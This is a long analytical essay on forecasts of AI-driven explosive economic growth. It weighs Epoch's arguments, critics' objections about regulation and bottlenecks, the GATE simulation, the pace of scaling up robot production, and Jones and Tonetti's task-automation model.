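Both men later left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company's long-term goal is to fully automate valuable work across the economy, according to its website, as quoted in Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). That gave them a financial interest in the subject. The move also drew criticism, including *You Better Mechanize*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes many of the arguments they made in a long interview about it.

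In that interview, they seem to have been more confident of explosive growth than in the review. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, who had invested in Mechanize, describes them in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) as convinced that the economy will double every year or two, which means growth of 41 to 100% a year. He also says that they expect AI to match people in all areas in 2045 or later, and that they reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

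These views are consistent. In the review, fast growth comes mainly from large numbers of AI workers throughout the economy, and the chess results suggest that software research alone would not quite sustain its own acceleration.

Erdil now expects automation sooner than he once did. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that in early 2025 he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, which means 2055 at the soonest. By November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He also gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Erdil still doubts that AI could improve itself very far with a fixed amount of computing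 power. For 2027 he expects robots that can do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. He and Besiroglu had thought physical work might be the slowest to automate.

Erdil now works at Google DeepMind. Besiroglu has worked there since August 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which cites his LinkedIn profile. If full automation arrived around 2040, growth would have sixty years left in the century to pass 30%, and even a slow, 40-year rollout would end by 2080. On Erdil's current dates, the odds for this century therefore depend mostly on the economic objections and much less on when the AI arrives.

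## Regulation and institutions: Epoch's case and its critics

Even if AI could do every job cheaply, governments might not allow it. Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection more plausible than it was a decade earlier, because AI now depends on huge amounts of data and computing power. Data centres are hard to hide, copyright law could cut off much of the data, and a few frightening failures could push politicians to act. They still put the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth at 10–33%.

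### Why Erdil and Besiroglu expect rules to give way

Epoch considers three kinds of rules. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, as they now restrict nuclear power. They could ban unsupervised AI from courtrooms, hospitals and similar places. Or they could interpret copyright so broadly that developers could hardly make money from AI.

The main reason to doubt that such rules would last is the size of the gains. If AI could multiply output many times over, any government that held it back would give up enormous wealth and might fall behind its rivals militarily. The rules would have to withstand that pressure for decades, possibly worldwide.

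Enforcement would also get harder as software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one estimate that better software halves the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems every 9 months, and another that it does so every 16 months. At those rates, a rule for training runs above 10^27 operations would have to lower its threshold tenfold every two and a half to four and a half years to keep catching equally capable systems. The human brain shows that learning can take very little energy and data. If AI became that efficient, policing its training would be like keeping track of every child born in the world.

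But growth depends on using AI, not just training it. At their estimate of $15,000 per AI worker, 100 million AI workers would need $1.5 trillion of hardware, which nobody could hide. Hospitals and banks also operate in public and could lose their licences for breaking a ban. Cheap training therefore weakens a ban on training AI much more than a ban on using it.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has not stopped more countries from getting the bomb, because the incentives are so strong. They think the incentives to adopt AI are closer to the incentives to get the bomb than to the incentives to build power stations. The comparison fits having AI better than using it widely, because a state could use AI in its army and laboratories and still forbid AI teachers. Military rivalry would push it to allow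 AI in the rest of its economy only if it worried that rival economies would outgrow its own.

Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to keep its industrial technology from spreading. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Britain repealed the bans as futile. Britain still wanted the machines in its own factories, so the example is good evidence that one country cannot keep a valuable technology to itself, but weak evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there are few precedents, because hardly any technology could raise output tenfold.

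### Delays, reserved tasks and lasting global rules

People who say regulation will prevent explosive growth may mean that rules will delay AI, reserve some tasks for people, or hold for decades everywhere. These claims have different consequences.

If a ban holds AI back for 15 years and then ends, the same gain arrives 15 years later, and perhaps faster, because the technology would have improved in the meantime. The delay matters for a forecast that ends in 2100, but it doesn't change whether growth ever passes 30%. Rules that slow the rollout itself are more effective at keeping growth below that level. If regulators approved AI for one profession at a time, they could spread even a large gain over so many years that growth never reached 30%.

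Rules that reserve tasks for people limit the total gain. With σ at 0.5, a decade of 30% growth, which is a fourteenfold gain, is impossible if people keep more than about 27% of tasks and displaced workers and machines can move to those tasks. If they can't move, reserving 7% is enough to rule it out. A shorter burst above 30% would still be possible, and the limit would disappear if governments repealed the rules.

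To keep world growth below 30% a year, lasting rules also have to cover nearly every country. Suppose a country with 1% of world output lifts its restrictions and grows by 40% a year, while the rest of the world continues at 3%. After about 18 years it would be large enough to pull world growth above 30%. A country with a quarter of world output would need only about seven years. This is a simplification, since a very small country might run out of land, energy or imports first. But a few holdouts could still undo a restriction that most of the world kept.

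Rules would therefore keep growth below 30% permanently only if they lasted nearly everywhere and either reserved many tasks for people or made the rollout very slow. Erdil and Besiroglu have a strong argument against a coordinated global ban, but a weaker answer to a slow, uncoordinated rollout in which each country delays for its own reasons.

### Clancy's many small bottlenecks

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation and was then at Open Philanthropy, expects something like that. *The Great Inflection*, a June 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*, defines explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. They take this to mean about 20% a year, which is lower than Epoch's threshold of 30% but has to last a decade rather than a single year.

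| | Clancy | Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive growth if AI can do most or all human tasks | 10–20% | 65% |
| Where the probability lies | Mostly near the bottom of the explosive range | Not stated |
| Closing position | Faster growth, but probably not explosive | Anything from 25% to 75% is reasonable |

Besiroglu also gave such AI about an 80% chance of arriving this century. Multiplying that by 65% gives 52%, close to the even odds in the review he and Erdil published three months later. Clancy's 10–20% was the probability of explosive growth, which he expected to be near 20% a year, so his probability of 30% growth would presumably be lower.

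Clancy argues that many obstacles, each too small to slow AI down alone, would do so together. Robots may be hard to build. Many jobs leave no written record to train on, so an AI might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. American law often requires cars to be sold through dealers, new drugs to pass clinical trials, and doctors, plumbers and accountants to have licences. People may also insist on human judges and politicians. Some of the extra intelligence would be wasted on contests such as advertising and patent disputes, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

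Several small obstacles together can limit output far more than any one of them alone. Suppose ten unrelated obstacles each keep AI out of a different 3% of tasks. If σ is 0.5 and workers and machines can move freely between tasks, output could still rise about 1,100-fold with just one obstacle in place. With all ten, which cover 30% of tasks, it could rise only 11-fold. Clancy expects people to clear the obstacles eventually, but slowly, and thinks new ones may take their place.

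Besiroglu replies that the rewards for removing obstacles would be unusually large. He estimated that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year, which would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $10,000 in ten years. He also suggests that resistance could weaken as human labour lost its value. AI could help governments suppress protests, companies could put data centres far from cities, and the people who profited from AI could come to shape the rules. He calls this prospect very unfortunate.

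Clancy points out that this reply assumes what it needs to show. AI has to become very powerful before it can transform politics, and the obstacles might keep it from becoming that powerful. The timing supports him, because governments would write many of the rules while workers still had votes and bargaining power. These rules might not last, but they could slow the early rollout.

Besiroglu suggests running many experiments at once. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs together instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again a year later. Better experimental design and computer simulations could also save time. Parallel testing would probably work well for rockets and chips. It would help less with a disease that progresses slowly, because a hundred simultaneous trials take as long as one, and researchers cannot use the results of one trial to design another that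 is already running.

Clancy's strongest evidence is that past automation did not speed up growth. Besiroglu answers that each earlier machine automated a small part of production and required costly changes around it, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks with few changes. Early evidence on adoption favours Besiroglu. A speaker on Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles have not appeared so far. But software can spread quickly through offices without removing the obstacles in medicine, farming or construction, which are the ones that matter for Clancy's argument.

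### Hammond's doubts about the models

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond questions whether growth models can support such forecasts. He calls Davidson's report and Epoch's review useful thought experiments but finds their methods limited. He expects an intelligence explosion and much faster scientific progress, but finds sustained 30% growth hard to imagine.

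Hammond's first complaint is that the result is too sensitive to how much output rises when machines and AI workers double. If output slightly less than doubles, growth eventually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles, output accelerates towards infinity. Erdil and Besiroglu count on new ideas to make up any shortfall, but Hammond expects the returns to research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply.

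Hammond's doubt is reasonable, since nobody has measured those returns with billions of artificial researchers. But the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu use already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which he presents as a separate problem.

Hammond also compares AI workers to guest workers in Qatar, where the supply of migrants is almost unlimited, so an additional worker adds little. This is a good reason to expect low wages, but not necessarily slow growth, because total output can still rise quickly if buildings and equipment multiply along with the workers.

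Another problem is aggregation from one firm or city to the whole economy. New York may become more productive as talented people move there, but the places they leave lose out. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits and make more pizza until customers get tired of it and buy hamburgers instead. Better ways of making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. Some of the research Hammond cites here criticises older models, in which a larger population permanently raises the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use a semi-endogenous model, which avoids that prediction. The pizza example still applies because it depends on what people want to buy.

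Hammond adds that people remain the final consumers. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would exceed demand and create waste like China's empty cities. Even the rich have only 24 hours a day, so the comedian Jay Leno, who collects cars, gets little extra use out of each new one. These limits seem more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it, since most people are still far poorer than those who might run out of things to buy.

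Hammond's argument about institutions is more relevant to the next few decades. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's economy has grown by about 15% in single years, so 30% would be only double that rate. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. He compares this to a car, where a person can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly. He thinks growth that broke through today's regulations would involve massive violations of property rights and a change of regime.

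If a building permit takes five years to obtain and the economy grows by 30% a year, output will be 3.7 times as large by the time construction starts. Either the permit system changes or growth slows. Hammond has good reason to doubt that today's institutions could handle such growth, but he does not show that different institutions couldn't. He forecasts a series of temporary speed-ups as AI spreads, with larger ones ending sooner. That forecast is compatible with a single year above 30%, which would meet Epoch's definition.

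### Higher productivity without higher output

Better technology can leave output unchanged even without regulation or weak institutions. The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath (2023), in *Economic Growth Blog*, gives a flat "No" to the question of whether AI will cause explosive growth. He argues that a society can use higher productivity either to produce more or to produce the same amount with fewer inputs.

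His example is an AI-guided machine that kills weeds with a laser. Suppose such inventions make farmland ten times as productive. Farmers could grow ten times as much food, but the world already produces enough to feed everyone. They could instead grow the same amount on a tenth of the land and leave the rest to nature, which would be a great environmental success but would not increase food production.

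Vollrath applies the same reasoning to work. If wages rose by 10% a year, someone who started working at 21 would earn almost four times as much by 35 and could retire or work a few hours a week. He gives explosive productivity growth about a 20% chance if AI can replace people in all tasks, but puts the chance of explosive growth in GWP close to zero.

For output to stay flat while productivity rises by 30% a year, inputs have to fall by 23% a year. After nine years, less than a tenth of the original land, labour and capital would still be in use. Society could keep this up for only a limited time. The freed resources would also have to stay idle, because output would rise if former farmland became housing or former farmers became nurses.

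The argument from leisure is also weaker under full automation, because people could stop working without reducing the labour that machines supply. Davidson put this to Vollrath, who replied that people might then choose to own fewer machines, since a family can use only so many robot servants. Vollrath agreed that demand for better health might never run out, and that billions of poor people would want much more than they have. He also allowed that productivity might level off only after rising a hundredfold or a thousandfold. These concessions make a probability near zero look too low, though his main point, that people might not want all the output AI could provide, still stands.

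### Government intervention in 2026

The first major interventions have concerned the release of powerful models rather than the jobs AI may do. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company suspended access for everyone (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and access returned the next day.

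A restriction of less than three weeks fits the view that rules on valuable AI do not last. It also shows that a government can take a leading model off the market almost at once when only a few companies can build one. Some government oversight of releases continued after the ban ended. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. In late June OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations that the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the official framework, which the administration reportedly completed in August but did not publish, is voluntary in name only.

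The European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the company behind it. These powers are more durable than the American ban, but they apply only in the EU.

All these measures can delay a model or limit where companies sell it. None reserves a large share of tasks for people or comes close to a lasting global agreement. They also apply to AI that cannot yet do all human work, so they do not show how governments would act if the gains were as large as Erdil and Besiroglu imagine. For now, the events of 2026 give little reason to move their estimate outside the 10–33% range.

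RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu expected such competition between states to erode rules. But the June ban ended after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, so its end is weak evidence that competition alone would be enough to erode them.

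## The pace of physical investment and Epoch's GATE model

Even if every government allowed AI to do every job, people would first have to build the chips, power stations, factories and robots. Benjamin Jones doubted that societies could replace so much old equipment in time. Erdil and Besiroglu give a 10–33% chance that a shortage of land, energy or capital prevents explosive growth, the same range they give for regulation.

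### Land, energy and the next bottleneck

Towns, roads and buildings cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold. Energy use has much more room to grow, because it is only about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Land is therefore the tighter limit, and Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. They consider this enough for explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less. Twenty years is slightly too long, because a hundredfold rise over that period averages 26% a year. To average 30%, a hundredfold rise would have to happen within about 17 years, and a 67-fold rise within 16. Both periods are still longer than the ten years that Davidson's stricter test requires.

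They also use history to estimate the chance that some bottleneck appears, whatever it turns out to be. Since the beginning of farming, the growth rate has risen by about 1.5 factors of ten, or roughly 30-fold. One bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. Erdil and Besiroglu apply a version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The chance of another bottleneck before growth rises by one more factor of ten is then

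1 − 1 / (1 + 1/1.5) = 40%.

The result depends little on the starting point. If growth has risen by two factors of ten, from 0.03% to 3%, the same rule gives 33%. But each figure rests on a single past event, so it is little more than a reminder that unexpected obstacles are fairly likely.

Erdil and Besiroglu lower the 40% for two reasons. First, doubling today's labour and capital together seems to come close to doubling output, which is well above what their model needs for growth to accelerate. Second, a rapidly growing number of AI workers could produce a burst of growth before the bottleneck took effect.

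### What construction delays do to growth

On capital, their main evidence is again China's peak growth of about 15% a year. They expect AI could help the world grow at twice that rate. But China could buy machines and technology from countries that already had them, which the world as a whole cannot do.

An appendix to their review works out the effect of delays. Output is Y = AK, and society sets aside a share s of it for investment. The amount I that becomes working capital adjusts only gradually to the amount set aside:

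dK/dt = I and dI/dt = η(sY − I).

The average delay is 1/η years. Without a delay, the economy would grow at the rate As. With one, its long-run growth rate is

g = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4As/η) − 1).

If η is much larger than As, capital adjusts much faster than the economy grows, and the delay barely slows growth. If η equals As, growth is 62% of what it would be without the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu expect delays of a few years. They conclude that delays would block explosive growth only if capital adjusted much more slowly than the economy grew.

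This is right for an economy that would otherwise grow far faster than 30% a year, but not for one near the threshold.

| Average delay | Growth if it would be 30% without delay | Growth without delay needed to reach 30% | The same, if every project takes exactly this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 39% | 41% |
| 2 years | 21% | 49% | 56% |
| 3 years | 19% | 60% | 78% |
| 5 years | 16% | 83% | 165% |

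The middle columns follow from their formula, in which some investment becomes productive almost immediately. A power station generates no electricity until it is finished, so the last column may be more realistic for large projects.

Their own assumptions, that each AI worker costs $15,000 and society saves 20% of its output, only just reach the threshold. With an average delay of three years, society would have to save about 36%. Delays therefore make cheap AI workers or high saving more important, though they don't rule out explosive growth.

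### How GATE works

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu mostly assume a saving rate and a pace of automation. *GATE*, which they developed with colleagues at Epoch, calculates both. It simulates the world economy in yearly steps from 2025. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, aiming to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. By default, the planner knows in advance how much computing power full automation will take.

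In the model, a dollar's worth of chips initially performs about 10^18 operations a year. The model multiplies the number of operations by an index of software quality to get *effective compute*. Hardware research improves only new chips, while software research also makes existing chips more useful. Both kinds of research have diminishing returns, and progress slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, set by default at 100,000 times the starting level for hardware and 10,000 times for software. About 30% of the chip stock fails or becomes obsolete each year.

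Some of the effective compute goes to training AI systems, and more training lets them do more tasks. Between the level C₀, where new automation begins, and the level C₁, where AI can do everything, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀).

Here C is the effective compute behind the most capable system, and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start. Every tenfold increase in compute automates the same number of tasks. If C₁ were a million times C₀, each tenfold increase would automate one sixth of the tasks that people did at the start.

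The rest of the compute runs AI workers. Each needs about 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and a billion times as many for the hardest. At the starting price, the chips for one worker on the hardest tasks would cost about $1 million. This is far more than the $15,000 in the 2023 review, although research lowers the cost as the simulation runs.

Output then depends on labour and ordinary capital:

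Y = A T^0.65 K^0.35,

where T combines human and AI work on all tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. By default, displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, and natural resources do not limit output. A stays constant, so AI does not speed up research outside computing. That omission makes the results too cautious. On the other hand, GATE treats AI software as a perfect substitute for people in every task, including physical ones, without requiring any robots.

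### The cost of building quickly

GATE represents supply limits by making equipment more expensive when society tries to add a lot of it at once. Let x be the amount of new equipment added in a year, as a share of the existing stock. The cost of each unit, compared with its cost when building slowly, is 1 + x/2 for ordinary capital. For chips it is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x).

| New equipment in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost of ordinary capital | Cost of chips |
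|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.15 times normal | 2.3 times normal |
| 100% | 1.5 times normal | 10 times normal |
| 300% | 2.5 times normal | 100 times normal |

Epoch chose the steep cost for chips because their supply chain depends on specialised machines and materials. Chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. GATE's values do not seem to make expansion too easy, since the capacity of Nvidia's chips had been doubling about every ten months by early 2026, while in GATE a similar expansion of all computing power would make new chips roughly ten times as expensive.

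However, GATE makes fast investment expensive but does not delay it, so a society that pays enough gets its chips in the same year. In reality, no amount of money could have produced chips in 2025 from factories that nobody had started to build.

### Growth at 30% and 40% automation

Cunningham (2025) reports in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 under GATE's default settings. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the model's developers, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the same settings give 23% growth as early as 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still found no break in the growth trend of American output.

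Epoch has published growth figures from different simulations that seem to contradict each other. In one, growth is above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. In another, growth is only 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, but Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles to that run: displaced workers could not move to other tasks, the planner greatly undervalued research, and the planner saw a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks.

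| Simulation | Share of tasks AI can do | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | Above 20% |
| Default | About 50–70% | Above 30% |
| With all three obstacles | 40% | 12% |
| With all three obstacles | Close to 100% | Above 30% |

Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to slow growth much more, and concluded that Baumol's effect is weaker than they had thought. But the growth rate at 30% automation also depends on how fast automation is advancing. Under GATE's formula, even unlimited AI labour for 30% of tasks can raise output only 1.8-fold while ordinary capital stays fixed, and about 2.5-fold once capital has caught up. At 20% growth a year, output would reach those limits in three to five years.

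For growth to stay that fast, AI has to take on more tasks almost immediately. It does so in GATE because the model's planner invests enormous sums from the first year. GATE's result is therefore weak evidence about bottlenecks in an economy that invests less.

### An optimal investment of $25 trillion

In *GATE*'s default simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. Major AI firms spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024, according to the rough estimate used to set up the model. The optimum is 125 times that amount, or about 80 times if actual spending also includes research on chips and AI software. For comparison, Potlogea and Ho cite OpenAI's Stargate project, a commitment of $500 billion in total.

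The world saves about 27% of its output for all purposes. Unless people consumed much less, investment in AI would have used nearly all the money that pays for new houses, roads and factories.

The planner accepts this because reaching full automation even a few years sooner is worth a great deal. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do all their work. Undervaluing research barely changes the initial investment, but adding doubt about full automation lowers it to about 15% of output, which is still more than $16 trillion.

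Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between these figures and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they cannot identify the gap's main cause. AI firms may capture only a small part of the benefits, or investors may fear regulation and taxes. Investors may also know about obstacles that GATE leaves out. When Epoch announced *GATE* in March 2025, it called a similar figure of nearly $20 trillion a year unrealistic and attributed such results to the missing robots.

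That explanation seems more convincing than a hundredfold mistake by investors, especially as nobody could have bought $25 trillion of chips in 2025 at any reasonable price. Because growth in the simulation's first decade depends on this investment, the 2035 date deserves little weight. GATE is more useful for comparing assumptions, such as whether displaced workers can change jobs.

GATE's developers mostly agree. Epoch AI states in the model's documentation that the results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts. Its *Impact report 2025* lists fitting the model to real-world data as future work. Erdil, who started the project, does not predict that American growth will average 30% over the next ten years. Cunningham quotes him as saying that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer" and that the model is uncertain. His remark concerns a ten-year average for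 one country, so it does not rule out a single year of world growth above 30%.

### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025) starts from the physical work that GATE leaves out. They suppose that AI can already do all cognitive work. AI first directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace those workers. With current physical technology, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year, and very small machines might later speed this up.

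A tenfold rise within a few years would be well above the 30% threshold, and copying once a year would mean 100% annual growth. Binder's estimate for a self-replicating economy, which he also presents in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), is about the same.

If these estimates do not already allow for construction time, the delay calculation implies that an average delay of two years would reduce growth from 100% a year to between 41 and 48%, depending on whether all projects take equally long. A five-year delay would reduce it to between 25 and 33%. An economy with such productive machines could therefore grow by more than 30% a year despite moderate delays, but very long delays might keep it below that rate.

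All these figures describe an economy that already has many capable robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long it would take to build that many, starting from today's production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
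| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière do not trust the trend for humanoids, since production is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If humanoids became able to do most manual work, manufacturers would first need factories, which take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car factory in the United States can take six to ten months.

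The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number in 2025. More dexterous hands would need many more reducers. However, reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are already plentiful.

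Wartime production shows how quickly manufacturers can respond. In the United States, annual production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. Growth in synthetic rubber production rose from almost nothing to 4.65-fold a year, although building that industry still took four years. These examples are encouraging for robots but less so for total output, because the American government could convert existing car factories to military production, while a whole economy has no outside factories to convert.

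Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They consider producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest plants. That would add only one robot a year for every 360 people in the world's workforce of 3.6 billion, though a robot could work longer hours than a person.

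If manufacturers made 10 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled production every year, the total would pass one billion in 2037, ignoring those that wore out. On these assumptions, the need to produce robots delays large-scale automation of manual work until about a decade after they become capable enough, but does not prevent it. The delay could be shorter if robots helped to build factories and more robots. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this out of their estimates, because it would matter only once many capable robots were at work.

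## Jones and Tonetti on the tasks that hold back growth

Robot factories can speed up growth only once robots can do most manual work. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford, ask how quickly machines have taken over tasks and how the same process would affect future growth. They make the most developed academic case that bottlenecks slow the acceleration, though growth can still explode in their model.

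Jones and Tonetti are still revising the paper. In the version of 15 January 2026, they set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5. In version 0.4, dated 29 March, they lowered σ to 0.3 and warned that the numbers may change. A later version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*. The figures below are from the March version unless otherwise stated.

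### Slowly improving people and fast-improving machines

In the model, production takes a fixed set of tasks, and people or machines can do each of them. Output of task i is

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ,

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and workers assigned to it, and ψₖᵢ and ψₗᵢ are what each machine and each worker produces. Firms hand the task to machines as soon as that is cheaper. At that moment both methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity.

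The gain from automating a task comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today would be "not much" better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker today would be twice as productive as the worker in about 19 years.

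Total factor productivity (TFP) then grows by

g = b + s × d,

where s is capital's share of income, d is the machines' lead in yearly improvement, and b covers everything else, including how fast people improve. For private business since 1950 this gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. Nearly all of the growth comes from the second term.

No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate this. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

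The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks on which they spend the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that things people find hard, such as complex arithmetic, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines.

To measure what automation contributed, Jones and Tonetti suppose that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, or in 1987 for sectors with shorter records, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In private business, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in machines would then have added little to growth.

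| Sector | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead, points per year (at least) | TFP growth per year | Share of that growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, from 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.7% | 57% |
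| Retail, from 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 | 1.8% | 50% |

The 87% depends heavily on σ. It drops to 57% with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ at 0.5, where it can exceed 100% because b is negative. ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation matter even more. If the true pace was half the estimate, the machines' minimum lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. Until they do, the explanation of past growth is plausible but the percentages are rough.

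### The evidence on σ

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labour. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* gives the example of an elasticity of 2, which means that if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 20% more equipment per worker. With an elasticity of 0.3, they use only about 3% more.

Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies in which the mean estimate of σ is 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ because the estimates also reflect automation.

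Their other evidence is the share of income paid for computers. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have kept growing. Instead it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers took over new tasks during those years. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it does little to establish whether σ is 0.2 or 0.5. That difference matters a great deal in the bottleneck formula for the case where AI does a fixed set of tasks in unlimited quantity.

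| σ | Gain from software, 2% of GDP | Gain from cognitive work, a third of GDP | Gain from half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti's own estimate for cognitive work therefore fell from 50% to just under 20% between January and March, though their assumptions about AI did not change. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones, in an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, puts the gain from half of all inputs at 19%. This matches the top row.

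With σ at 0.3, automating cognitive work would raise output by about 78% if all the displaced workers and machines moved to the remaining tasks. The simulations of the future allow for this movement.

### Automating goods and ideas together

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research. The stock of ideas, Q, grows according to

dQ/dt = q × R^λ × Q^φ,

where R is research spending, a fixed share of output, and q is a constant. They set λ at 1 and φ at −2, so ideas get harder to find about as steeply as in Davidson's calculation. Ideas improve both machines and people:

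ψₖᵢ = Q^θₖ × f(i) and ψₗᵢ = Q^θₗ.

With θₖ at 4.13 and θₗ at 0.5, a 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 4% more productive and people 0.5% more productive. Research spending comes out of total output, so automation also speeds up research, which restores the feedback loop between ideas and output.

The function f(i) describes how good machines are at each task, from the easiest to the hardest, and it accounts for much of the slowdown in growth. Jones and Tonetti fit it to the years from 1950 to 2023. It falls so steeply that each halving of the number of hard tasks still left to people requires machines to become more than ten times cheaper relative to people. At the historical pace, one halving takes about 41 years.

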